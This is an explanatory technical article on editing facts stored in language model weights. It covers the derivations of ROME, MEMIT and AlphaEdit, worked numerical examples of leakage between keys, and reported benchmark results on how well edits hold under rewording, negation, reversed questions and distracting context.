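$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z\left[o^* \mid x_j + p\right] + D_{KL}\left(P_z[\,\cdot \mid p'] \,\|\, P[\,\cdot \mid p']\right)$$

The first term gets smaller as the new answer $o^*$ ("Rome") becomes more probable after the edit prompt $p$. The second term penalizes any change $z$ makes to the model's predictions on the prompt $p'$, "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats the tower as a tower. Meng and colleagues call the failure this term guards against "essence drift", which still happens sometimes. After they edited GPT-2 XL to name Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model wrote that Microsoft had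 used the game for years "as a standard for Microsoft Office".

The search takes at most 20 steps and produces $v^*$, which can be any vector that makes the model output the target word and keeps the second term small. It doesn't have to resemble what training would have stored for a tower that really stood in Rome.

### Deriving the update

The matrix now has to return $v^*$ for $k^*$ and change as little as possible for all other keys. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys that the layer already stores, and the columns of $V$ their values. ROME looks for the new matrix $\hat{W}$ that solves

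$$\text{minimize } \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 \quad \text{such that } \hat{W}k^* = v^*$$

Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made $W$ the best possible matrix for the old keys and values, in the sense of least squares. Minimizing the error is then the same as minimizing the total squared change in the outputs for the old keys. The solution takes four steps:

1. Because $W$ is the best matrix without the constraint, it satisfies $WKK^T = VK^T$.
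2. With the constraint, the standard technique is to introduce a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers, one for each number in $v^*$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\hat{W}KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k^{*T}$.
3. Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing $C$ for $KK^T$, leaves $(\hat{W} - W)\,C = \Lambda k^{*T}$. Since $C$ is symmetric, $\hat{W} = W + \Lambda(C^{-1}k^*)^T$.
4. Multiplying this by $k^*$ must give $v^*$, which determines $\Lambda$.

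The complete update is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v^* - Wk^*}{(C^{-1}k^*)^T k^*}$$

The change is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. The product is a rank-one matrix, which is why the method is called Rank-One Model Editing.

Nobody has a list of the old keys or values, but the formula no longer contains the values $V$ and needs only the keys' statistics, $C$. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 keys recorded while GPT-2 XL processed Wikipedia articles. They included every token in the sampled articles, not just names. Each number on the diagonal of $C$ measures how large one component of the keys tends to be in ordinary text, and each of the other numbers measures how much two components go together. Only the proportions matter, because multiplying $C$ by a constant leaves the update unchanged.

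### How much of the change leaks

The same formula gives the effect on any other key $k'$:

$$\hat{W}k' - Wk' = \frac{(C^{-1}k^*)^T k'}{(C^{-1}k^*)^T k^*}\,(v^* - Wk^*)$$

The fraction is the share of the intended change that $k'$ receives. It equals 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key at right angles to $C^{-1}k^*$.

An example with two-number keys shows what this means. Let the tower's key be $k^* = (0.8, 0.6)$ and the Louvre's $k' = (0.6, 0.8)$. In the values, let the first number stand for Paris and the second for Rome. The original matrix returns $(7, 0)$ for both landmarks, so both are in Paris:

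$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The edit should give the tower the value $(0, 7)$. If $C$ is the identity matrix, meaning that both components are equally large in ordinary text and unrelated, the Louvre's share is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.8}{0.8^2 + 0.6^2} = 0.96$$

and the edited matrix is

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.6 & 0.8 \\ 5.6 & 4.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

It returns exactly $(0, 7)$ for the tower. But it returns $(0.28, 6.72)$ for the Louvre, which has all but moved to Rome too.

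Suppose the second component has a mean square four times that of the first, so that $C = \mathrm{diag}(1, 4)$. Then $C^{-1}k^* = (0.8, 0.15)$, and the Louvre's share falls to $0.60 / 0.73 = 0.82$. Its value becomes $(1.25, 5.75)$, which is closer to the original but still mostly Rome.

$C$ moves the change away from directions that are common in text. A key that points entirely along the common second direction, $(0, 1)$, now receives a share of 0.21 instead of 0.60, while the share for a key along the rare first direction, $(1, 0)$, rises from 0.80 to 1.10. Over keys with these statistics, the mean squared share still falls from 2.08 to 1.37. But the update does not specifically protect the Louvre, and a landmark whose key strongly overlaps with the tower's still gets most of the change.

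Real keys have thousands of components, so they have much more room to point in different directions. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the same share and showed that it measures how much two keys overlap after whitening, a transformation that makes all directions equally common. They calculated it for many pairs of facts in GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama models. In every layer of every model, the shares clustered tightly around zero but had long tails. Most pairs of facts therefore hardly affect each other, but a few overlap a good deal. Shares were generally closer to zero in larger models. Hu and colleagues attribute the overlap to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions and so cannot keep them all at right angles.

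A share describes the output of one layer, not the probability of an error, because later layers may weaken or amplify the disturbance before it reaches the answer. A small share often changes nothing a user could notice, but the disturbances can add up when someone edits the same matrix repeatedly.

### MEMIT: thousands of facts in several layers

ROME's constraint has room for only one new key. MEMIT, the method of *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, drops the constraint and puts the new facts into the sum of squared errors along with the old ones. Let $K_0$ and $V_0$ contain the old keys and values, and $K_1$ and $V_1$ the new ones:

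$$\text{minimize } \|\hat{W}K_0 - V_0\|^2 + \|\hat{W}K_1 - V_1\|^2$$

The solution again follows from setting the derivative to zero. The change to the matrix is

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^T\left(C_0 + K_1K_1^T\right)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^T]$$

$R$ is the difference between the values the matrix should return for the new keys and those it returns now. $C_0$ contains the same Wikipedia statistics as before, but their scale now matters. The constant $\lambda$, typically 15,000, works like the number of old associations to protect. The term $K_1K_1^T$ accounts for overlaps among the new keys, so the edits in a batch do not interfere with each other as they would if each were computed separately. The batch must not contain two different answers for the same subject and relation, much as two patches cannot assign different values to the same line.

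*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) presents ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, with ROME insisting on the new value and MEMIT only penalizing deviations from it. The difference is easy to see for a single edit, where MEMIT's formula reduces to ROME's update multiplied by

$$\frac{s}{1+s}, \qquad s = k^{*T}C_0^{-1}k^*$$

In the example with $C_0 = \mathrm{diag}(1, 4)$, $s$ is 0.73, so the tower would get 42 percent of the intended change. A larger $\lambda$ protects old facts better but weakens the new ones.

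MEMIT also spreads the edit across several layers. In GPT-J, these are layers 3 to 8, where causal tracing had shown the MLP layers to matter most. For each fact, MEMIT first finds a hidden state at layer 8 that makes the model give the new answer. It then updates layer 3 to supply one sixth of the difference between the current hidden state and the desired one, layer 4 to supply one fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT runs the model again after each layer, because each update alters the keys in all the layers above it. Spreading the edit keeps the change to each matrix fairly small, which earlier work had found to make edits more robust.

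### AlphaEdit: keeping the change away from old keys

MEMIT minimizes a single sum of the errors on old and new facts, so a change that reduces one error can increase the other. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proposes separating them by allowing only changes for which $\Delta K_0 = 0$, where $K_0$ contains the old keys. Then $(W + \Delta)K_0 = WK_0$, so the layer still returns the same values for the old keys. Such a change lies in the null space of $K_0$.

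To find the allowed changes, AlphaEdit splits $K_0K_0^T$ into its eigenvectors, which are directions at right angles to each other. The eigenvalue of each direction measures how much of the old keys lies along it. AlphaEdit keeps the directions with an eigenvalue of zero as the columns of a matrix $\hat{U}$ and forms the projection $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^T$. Multiplying any change by $P$ removes the part that would affect the old keys. The resulting update differs only slightly from MEMIT's, which appears here with an extra term for $K_p$, the keys of earlier edits:

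$$\Delta_{MEMIT} = RK_1^T\left(K_pK_p^T + K_1K_1^T + K_0K_0^T\right)^{-1}$$

$$\Delta_{AlphaEdit} = RK_1^TP\left(K_pK_p^TP + K_1K_1^TP + I\right)^{-1}$$

The identity matrix $I$ comes from a penalty on large changes. AlphaEdit calculates $P$ once for each edited layer and can reuse it for every later edit, so the method adds only one line of code to MEMIT.

In the two-number example, AlphaEdit could protect the Louvre's key, $(0.6, 0.8)$. The only remaining direction is then $(0.8, -0.6)$. Leaving out the penalty, the edited matrix would be

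$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} -15 & 20 \\ 20 & -15 \end{pmatrix}$$

This returns $(0, 7)$ for the tower and $(7, 0)$ for the Louvre, as intended. But the entries have changed by 15 and 20, because only a small part of the tower's key points in the allowed direction. ROME with $C$ equal to the identity changes them by only 4.2 and 5.6. A third landmark with the unprotected key $(1, 0)$ would go from $(5, 0)$ to $(-15, 20)$. With the penalty, AlphaEdit would make a much smaller change and miss its target. Protecting a second key in a different direction would leave no allowed direction.

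This last problem also arises in real models. Fang and colleagues represent the old knowledge by keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, while a key in Llama 3 8B has 14,336 components. With so many keys, hardly any directions have an eigenvalue of exactly zero, so AlphaEdit treats every eigenvalue up to 0.01 as zero. The mathematical guarantee is exact only for a true null space, and even then it covers only the keys in the sample. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, add that the guarantee also depends on finding the right key for the subject, and that the sample is taken before any editing.

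### The original scores

The papers that introduced the three methods reported the following results on CounterFact. ROME's are for single edits, each made to the original model.

| Method | Model | Edits | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 1 at a time | 100.0 | 96.4 | 78.1 → 75.4 |
| ROME | GPT-J | 1 at a time | 99.9 | 99.1 | 83.0 → 78.9 |
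| MEMIT | GPT-J | 10,000 together | 98.9 | 88.6 | 83.5 → 73.7 |
| MEMIT | GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights) | 10,000 together | 97.2 | 82.2 | 81.6 → 70.8 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 2,000 in batches of 100 | 99.5 | 94.0 | 78.5 → 66.4 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-J | 2,000 in batches of 100 | 99.8 | 96.4 | 83.1 → 75.5 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2,000 in batches of 100 | 98.9 | 94.2 | 89.5 → 67.9 |

In 2022, ROME stood out because it did well on all three measures at once. Its overall score on GPT-2 XL was 89.2. The next best method, fine-tuning with a limit on how far each weight could move, scored 66.9. It left neighboring facts intact, but its edits carried over to only 48.7 percent of paraphrases. Fifteen volunteers who compared texts from both methods were 1.8 times as likely to find ROME's more consistent with the new fact, though they found its writing somewhat less fluent. On 10,000 zsRE records,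 ROME had an efficacy of 99.8 percent. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a research tool, not as a practical way to update models.

MEMIT made locate-and-edit methods look practical. On GPT-J, ROME's overall score fell to 50.3 when it made 10,000 CounterFact edits one after another, while MEMIT scored 85.8. MEMIT also inserted 10,000 true facts from zsRE with 96.7 percent efficacy and 89.7 percent on paraphrases. The 10,000 edits took about seven and a half hours. Some relations were harder to edit than others, especially the sport an athlete plays.

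AlphaEdit then seemed to resolve the conflict between new and old facts. In the same test on Llama 3 8B, MEMIT scored only 65.7 for efficacy and 51.6 for neighborhood. Suresh and Hariharan later confirmed AlphaEdit's efficacy, paraphrase and neighborhood scores on all three models, but could not reproduce its fluency and consistency scores. They also found that AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven across newer models.

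Even so, Llama 3's neighborhood score dropped by more than 21 points under a method designed to preserve old knowledge. The leakage formula suggests that the keys of CounterFact's neighborhood subjects probably overlap with those of the edited subjects, and a random sample of Wikipedia facts may not protect them.

### Editing by gradient instead

Fine-tuning and MEND don't look for a stored key and value. Plain fine-tuning repeats gradient steps until the model gives the new answer. With only one example, it tends to overfit. In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, the fine-tuned model gave the new answer every time but got nearly 90 percent of the neighborhood prompts wrong.

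MEND's auxiliary networks take the two vectors whose product is the gradient for one token: the layer's input $u$, and a vector $\delta$ that measures how the error depends on the layer's output. They turn these into $\tilde{u}$ and $\tilde{\delta}$, and the edit is

$$\tilde{W} = W - \alpha\,\tilde{\delta}\tilde{u}^T$$

with a learned step size $\alpha$. For each token this is a rank-one change, as in ROME, but its direction comes from practice on a large set of example edits. During this practice, the networks learn to make the new answer probable for reworded prompts while keeping predictions on unrelated inputs the same. In GPT models, Mitchell and colleagues always edited the MLP layers of the last three blocks, whatever the fact. On GPT-J, in a task of changing how a passage continues, MEND succeeded in 88 percent of cases, compared with 80 percent for fine-tuning, and did less damage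 to the model. For several edits at once, MEND simply adds up the separate changes. In a small question-answering model, success fell from 98 percent for one edit to 67 percent for 125.

Fine-tuning's bad reputation may be undeserved. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) attributes the method's poor results to flawed implementations. A corrected version that changes only selected parts of the model outperformed the leading editing methods. It also worked with 100,000 edits and on models with up to 72 billion weights.

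### What a reviewer can read from the change

The millions of numbers that a ROME edit changes are unreadable compared with the two-line patch for the travel program. In GPT-2 XL, two vectors determine all of these changes, $\Lambda$ with 1,600 numbers and $C^{-1}k^*$ with 6,400, but neither contains the words "Eiffel Tower" or "Rome".

The position of the important changes doesn't help identify the edited fact either. In the program, the changed line is the tower's own entry. But Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that ROME and MEMIT edits depend on the same subset of weights whichever fact they change. They identified this subset from a set of training edits, and switching it off also reversed more than 70 percent of edits outside that set.

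Software can recover some of the missing information. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed. For ROME edits, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, trained part of the model to name the new answer from the edited matrix, without the original weights or the prompt. After training on 600 edited matrices, it was right for 99 percent of new edits in GPT-2 XL and 91 percent in Qwen2.5 7B. Youssef and colleagues think this works mainly because the edit makes the new answer far too prominent. A reviewer with such a decoder would learn that the edit involves Rome, but would still have to search for the landmark that moved there.

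## Does an edit hold when the question is worded differently?

The wording of a question makes no difference in the travel program. The original paraphrase scores of ROME and AlphaEdit suggest that it makes little difference to weight edits either, but they only compare the new answer with the old one, on prompts that name the same subject and expect the same reply. Success rates fell sharply when researchers let edited models write their own answers or changed the prompts more.

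### From 96 percent to 38.5 percent

Yang and colleagues drew their QAEdit benchmark questions from Google searches (the Natural Questions dataset), quiz questions (TriviaQA) and short factual questions collected by OpenAI (SimpleQA). GPT-4 identified each question's subject, which ROME and MEMIT need, and paraphrased the question. The researchers then edited three models, one fact at a time, and scored every edit twice, once the way editing research usually does and once the way ordinary question-answering tests do.

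The two procedures differ in the prompt, how the model generates its answer, where the output ends, and how it is scored. Editing researchers give the model only the question used in the edit, whereas an ordinary test puts an instruction such as "Please answer the question" before it. Editing researchers also use teacher forcing, in which the test program feeds the model the correct answer's earlier tokens. They cut off the output at the length of the correct answer and count matching tokens. In an ordinary test, the model continues from its own words until it produces a stop signal, such as a period or a new line, and a judge (here GPT-4o-mini) marks the whole answer right or wrong.

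Teacher forcing can give a high score to an answer that the model would not have written. For example, an edited model might answer "Albert Einstein" when asked "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" The correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". The model's first token is wrong, but the test program replaces it with "Wilhelm", and from there the model easily predicts "Conrad" and "Röntgen". If each word counts as one token, two of the three tokens match, so the score is 67 percent.

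Cutting off the output at the length of the correct answer hides a different problem, which is that an edited model can start with the right answer and then go wrong. One edited model answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" but then kept repeating the name. Another answer began correctly with "April 1st" and continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

The figure of 38.5 percent is the average of six methods on Llama-2-7b-chat. The averages over all three models are similar, and they show that QAEdit itself is not much harder than the older datasets. Most of the drop comes from the scoring:

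| Edits | Edit prompt, customary → ordinary scoring | Paraphrase, customary → ordinary scoring |
|---|---|---|
| zsRE, average of all methods and models | 95.6 → 43.8 | 79.2 → 40.0 |
| CounterFact, average | 96.5 → 55.7 | 40.5 → 28.3 |
| QAEdit, average | 95.6 → 38.9 | 77.9 → 35.1 |
| ROME, Llama-3-8b on QAEdit | 98.7 → 69.1 | 86.5 → 57.0 |
| MEMIT, same | 96.7 → 64.9 | 88.6 → 56.6 |
| Fine-tuning (FT-M), same | 100.0 → 56.0 | 98.8 → 57.6 |
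| WISE, same | 91.0 → 12.1 | 87.6 → 13.8 |
| GRACE, same | 99.9 → 1.8 | 36.6 → 10.3 |

GRACE and WISE, which keep their corrections outside the original weights, lower the averages a great deal. When edited with the three methods in the table that change the original weights, Llama-3-8b still answered 63 percent of the QAEdit questions correctly on average. That is far below 96 percent, but it is a large improvement because the model had answered all of these questions wrongly before. Rewording the question lowered ROME's score by another 12 points.

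The paraphrase scores on CounterFact are much lower than the 90-odd percent in the original papers. The customary scoring that Yang and colleagues reproduced requires the model to produce the new answer, not just rate it as more likely than the old one. For ROME in Llama-3-8b, ordinary scoring, in which the model writes freely, gave a higher score than the customary method (49.1 percent, compared with 42.2), perhaps because the model can reach the answer a few words later.

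Yang and colleagues also changed the conditions separately, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama-3-8b. Arranged so that each row adds one change to the row above, their results are:

| Condition | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customary scoring | 98.5 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| Instruction before the question | 93.0 | 90.7 | 93.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| No teacher forcing | 85.1 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
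| Judge instead of matching tokens | 78.3 | 70.4 | 75.1 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| Output runs until a stop signal | 55.6 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

The last row is lower than the main results for the same model, and it isn't obvious why, so the steps between rows are more informative than the endpoints. For ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning, the largest loss comes from letting the model finish its answer. If the model gives the right name and then rambles, the answer is no use to a user, but the edit has still held. With GRACE, just putting an instruction before the question made most edits fail to take effect.

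These are all single edits, and they mostly left unrelated answers alone. Under ordinary scoring on QAEdit, specificity in Llama-3-8b was 92 percent for ROME and 88 percent for MEMIT, but only 61 percent for fine-tuning. After 1,000 edits made one after another, average success on QAEdit fell to 9.3 percent across all methods and models, and specificity fell to about 21 percent. Fine-tuning's success rate was still 40.5 percent, while ROME and MEMIT never exceeded 0.2 percent, or 0.7 percent on paraphrases. In a separate test of batch sizes on Llama-3-8b, MEMIT did best with all edits in a single batch, but neither MEMIT nor fine-tuning reached 30 percent for 1,000 edits at any batch size.

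Standard benchmarks may overstate how well even a single edit holds. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) made structured changes to the meaning of prompts and found that editing consistently made models less certain of their answers, an effect those benchmarks don't detect.

### Prompts that contain "not"

In every paraphrase test so far, the new answer is the correct one. An edit that made "English" likely after any mention of Danielle Darrieux would pass them all. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) suspect that locate-and-edit methods do something close to this. They compare editing to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny, meaningless change to a picture of a panda makes a classifier output "gibbon". Both methods search for the easiest change that produces a chosen output, and that change need not involve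 the meaning of the sentence.

To test this, they needed prompts for which the new answer is wrong, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They tried MEMIT, AlphaEdit and seven related methods, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100, and counted how often the new answer came out. They also ran the experiment the other way round, with the negated sentence as the edit prompt. MEMIT's results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were as follows, in percent:

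| Dataset | Normal edit, normal prompt | Normal edit, negated prompt | Negated edit, negated prompt | Negated edit, normal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that "is" and "is not" make very little difference, either when the method writes the edit or when the model uses it, and that all nine methods fail on all four datasets. But on Wiki-Counterfact, the new answer followed a negated prompt in only 4 to 8 percent of cases, whichever method had made the edits. Liu and colleagues describe these error rates as higher than on the other datasets, but their own tables show the opposite. Normal edits also succeed less often on Wiki-Counterfact, but that explains only a small part of the difference. An edited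 model can evidently respond to "not" on some kinds of prompt.

The editing method explains the results for negated edits. The key represents only the subject, so it is the same whether the sentence contains "is" or "is not". The search for the new value rewards "English" after "is not" and doesn't penalize it after "is", so the edit makes "English" more likely in both cases.

Ordinary training has a similar weakness. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on documents plainly labeled at the start as synthetic and meant to instill something false. The models could recognize the warning when asked, but they still absorbed the claims. The warnings weakened the resulting beliefs only when the claims were egregiously false.

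### The control that was missing

The 69.4 percent figure means little without knowing how often an unedited model repeats its answer after "not", which Liu and colleagues don't report. If Llama 3 would complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French" before any editing, then the edited model handles its new fact much as it handled the old one.

Two later studies of unedited models suggest that this is largely what happens. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and inserted "not" or an equivalent. Depending on the model, 37 to 71 percent of the answers stayed the same, such as "Madrid" for "What is not the capital of Spain?" The rate was 40 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 52 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 71 percent for Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. *How Language Models Process Negation*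 (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had models choose between two completions of sentences like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly 95.2 percent of the time without the "not" but 50.5 percent of the time with it, no better than guessing.

MEMIT's edited facts appeared after "not" about 71 percent as often as on normal prompts (69.4 divided by 98.2), which is practically the same as the rate for unedited Llama 3.1. The match is partly luck, since the models, questions and scoring all differ, and Llama 3.1's own rate was 57 percent on one set of factual questions and 87 percent on the other. Still, the comparison makes the negation result much weaker evidence of a problem specific to editing, because an edited fact that still appears after "not" may be behaving like any other fact in the model.

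There is also reason to expect edited facts to do somewhat worse than original facts on negated prompts, because edits tend to make the new answer extremely probable. Yoon and colleagues found that models repeat an answer despite the negation more often when they are more confident in it, because the mechanism that handles negation has to suppress that answer and may be too weak to do so. A fair control would therefore run the same negated prompts on the unedited model and compare edited facts with original facts in which the model is equally confident.

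The weakness seems to lie more in how models process the sentence than in how they store the fact. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, adding "not" nearly always shifted the probabilities in the right direction, but attention in the later layers then promoted the familiar answer. Disabling that attention raised Llama-3.1's score on negated sentences from 50.5 to 67.8 percent. Writing more facts into the model is unlikely to fix this. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) reports using AlphaEdit to insert negated facts. The edits helped slightly with negated text but worsened results on the original, un-negated examples of one benchmark.

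### Judging the same statement true or false

In their other test, whose results are harder to dismiss, Liu and colleagues joined the edit prompt and the new answer into a statement ("The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English") and told the model to reply only "True" or "False". After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced the new answer 93.4 percent of the time but called the statement true in only 37.3 percent of the cases counted. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the figures were 98.2 and 64.6 percent. After AlphaEdit edits, Llama called the statement true more often (76.5 percent) and Qwen less often (31.2 percent).

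This test also lacks a full control. Liu and colleagues assume that completing a sentence and judging it are about equally difficult, but they don't show how often unedited models call a statement true when they can complete it correctly. The large gap between Qwen and Llama under the same method suggests that some models are generally less likely to answer "True". Liu and colleagues do provide a partial comparison with the model before editing, because they left out statements that the model called true both before and after the edit. Most of the remaining statements are ones the model rejected before the edit. Qwen still rejected most of these afterward, even though the edit had changed how it completed the sentence.

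*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) calls this pattern "surface compliance", meaning that the model produces the requested words but keeps the old belief. This is plausible for ROME and MEMIT because a value can make "English" a likely next word without supporting any other use of the fact. Multiple-choice questions can similarly expose the old answer.

### When the prompt doesn't name the subject

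The edit is stored at the key for "Eiffel Tower", so it takes effect only when a prompt produces something close to that key. A question about landmarks in Rome doesn't, so the edit is unlikely to make the model mention the tower. In the travel program, a search by city would scan the same table and find the tower.

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, measured this in a study that they extended until 2026. One of their edits changes "Paris is the capital of" from France to England. The reverse question is "What is the capital of England?", and the answer should now be Paris. They kept only edits for which the unedited model gave the original reverse answer, here London. In Llama 3 8B, the results were:

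| Method | Edit prompt | Reverse question | Reverse question, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7 | 0.2 | 34.9 |
| MEMIT | 97.7 | 0.2 | 28.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.5 | 0.9 | 30.2 |
| New fact in the prompt (IKE) | 98.0 | 51.8 | 76.8 |

A source-code patch might not pass this test perfectly either. If a program's table listed capitals by city, changing the entry for Paris from France to England would leave the entry for London in place, and a search for England's capital would find both. So it is a little unfair to fault an edit because the model still answers London. But the edit should at least have made Paris a more likely answer, and with most methods the probability of Paris stayed the same or fell.

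As with negation, ordinary training has the same problem. Models that learn "A is B" often cannot answer the question from B to A, a failure known as the reversal curse. IKE, which leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt with some worked examples, succeeded with reversed questions about half the time. The same model can therefore often use a fact in reverse when the prompt states it.

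Whether an edit carries over to the reverse question seems to depend on how a model represents relations. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained language models on a dataset of related facts. Some of these models came to represent a relation much like a matrix between two entities, which can be read from either side, and in those models edits did carry over. Diffusion language models can also read in both directions and fill in a blank anywhere in a sentence, but *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* points out that an edit fitted to one key may still have no effect when the question starts from the other end of the statement. The paper proposes writing keys from both sides.

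### Edits that withstand distraction

Even a prompt that names the subject and uses the original wording can bring back the old answer if the text before it points that way. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, built a benchmark called CHED to measure this. For 21,782 CounterFact edits, they had GPT-4o mini write short sentences to put before the edit prompt. An edit counted as successful only if the model's next 50 tokens contained the new answer and not the old one. The examples below belong to an edit that turns Michael Jordan from a basketball player into a soccer player, and the scores are averages over 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

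| Preceding sentence mentions | Example | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no sentence) | | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| The new answer | soccer | 93.6 | 95.1 |
| Something related to the subject | Magic Johnson | 82.2 | 89.0 |
| Something related to the old answer | FIBA, the basketball federation | 72.7 | 83.1 |
| The old answer | basketball | 46.4 | 55.4 |

The last row probably overstates the problem. After "He started playing basketball in high school", calling Jordan a basketball player is a sensible continuation, whatever the model has stored. The FIBA sentence is a better test because it doesn't mention Jordan, and MEMIT's score still fell by 18 points. Random sentences did much less damage. The same sentences were more disruptive as a user's message than as part of the model's own text, which is a concern for chatbots.

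CoRE is Park and colleagues' modification of MEMIT. The beginnings that MEMIT puts before the prompt start with neutral words like "Therefore" and have little to do with the fact. CoRE builds them from the subject, the old answer and the new answer. It also adds a penalty to the search:

$$\mathcal{L}_{prefix} = \frac{\lambda}{LD}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i<j}\|h_i^{\ell} - h_j^{\ell}\|^2$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ when the prompt follows beginning $i$, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ is the length of the vectors and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows when different beginnings lead to different hidden states, so it favors a value that works the same way after all of them. Success on paraphrases also rose, from 73.2 to 79.7 percent, with no loss of specificity or general ability compared with MEMIT. However, robustness alone doesn't show that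 an edit is good. EMMET, another relative of MEMIT, kept 78 percent of its edits even when a sentence with the old answer came before the prompt, but the model's average score on five general tests fell from 49.9 to 7.4 percent.

The simplest way to make an edit hold across paraphrases is to train on them. De Cao and colleagues noticed in 2021 that fine-tuning on a single question often corrected the answer to that question but not to its rewordings. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) therefore also trains on paraphrases that the model generates itself, along with unrelated facts to limit side effects. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, the corrected form of fine-tuning had the best paraphrase scores in six of nine combinations of model and dataset, and adding varied training text improved the scores further.

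Edits that teach a model longer texts can also depend on context. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) examined edits that train a model to reproduce a whole passage word for word. The edited models recalled facts from late in the passage worse than those near its start, because during training each fact had always followed everything before it. Putting the earlier text before the question restored most of the facts' lost probability, but this has little practical use because a user who already had that text would rarely need to ask.

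## Does one edit leave unrelated facts alone?

When an engineer changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome in the travel program, the Louvre stays in Paris, and the tower's height, if the table lists it, stays the same. The first tests of ROME and MEMIT suggested that weight edits are almost as well contained. Later tests confirmed this for prompts that don't mention the edited subject. But when the tower's name appears in the text, a single edit can make the model answer questions unrelated to the tower's location wrongly.

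### Neighborhood prompts and the good early scores

CounterFact's neighborhood prompts are about other subjects that have the same answer the edited subject had before the edit. After the edit to Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, for example, the model should still complete "The native language of Montesquieu is" with French.

An edit is specific if it leaves the model's behavior on unrelated facts unchanged, even where that behavior was wrong. Before editing, GPT-2 XL described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model still described Millikan as an astronomer. After KnowledgeEditor or MEND made the same edit, the model described Millikan as working in medicine too.

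ROME's neighborhood score of 75.4 in GPT-2 XL was close to the unedited model's 78.1, partly because ROME is fairly precise and partly because the test is easy. A prompt about the Louvre never produces the Eiffel Tower's key, so the edit can affect the answer only through leakage between overlapping keys, which is close to zero for most pairs of facts. The score also compares only two answers, so the Louvre would count as unaffected even if "Vatican" became its most likely location, as long as Paris remained more likely than Rome.

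Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found that a model's internal vectors often place a sentence closer to one that shares its words than to one that shares its meaning. Edits likewise spread to unrelated prompts that share words with the edit prompt. CounterFact picks the wording of its neighborhood prompts at random ("native language" rather than "mother tongue"), so many of them don't test the hardest case, in which an unrelated prompt shares the edit prompt's wording.

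The zsRE test is easier still, because it asks about a fact picked at random. In GPT-2 XL, the share of correct answers was 24.2 percent both before editing and after ROME edits, and every other method scored between 23.2 and 24.9. Meng and colleagues concluded that this score is not a sensitive measure of damage. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) counted unchanged answers instead of correct ones, and reported 99.2 percent for ROME and 99.6 percent for MEMIT on zsRE in GPT-J. The scores of 24 and 99 percent both mean that a single edit made almost no difference to these questions. Counting unchanged answers can reveal damage. On CounterFact, fine-tuning one layer left only 1 percent of the neighborhood answers unchanged, compared with 94 percent for ROME.

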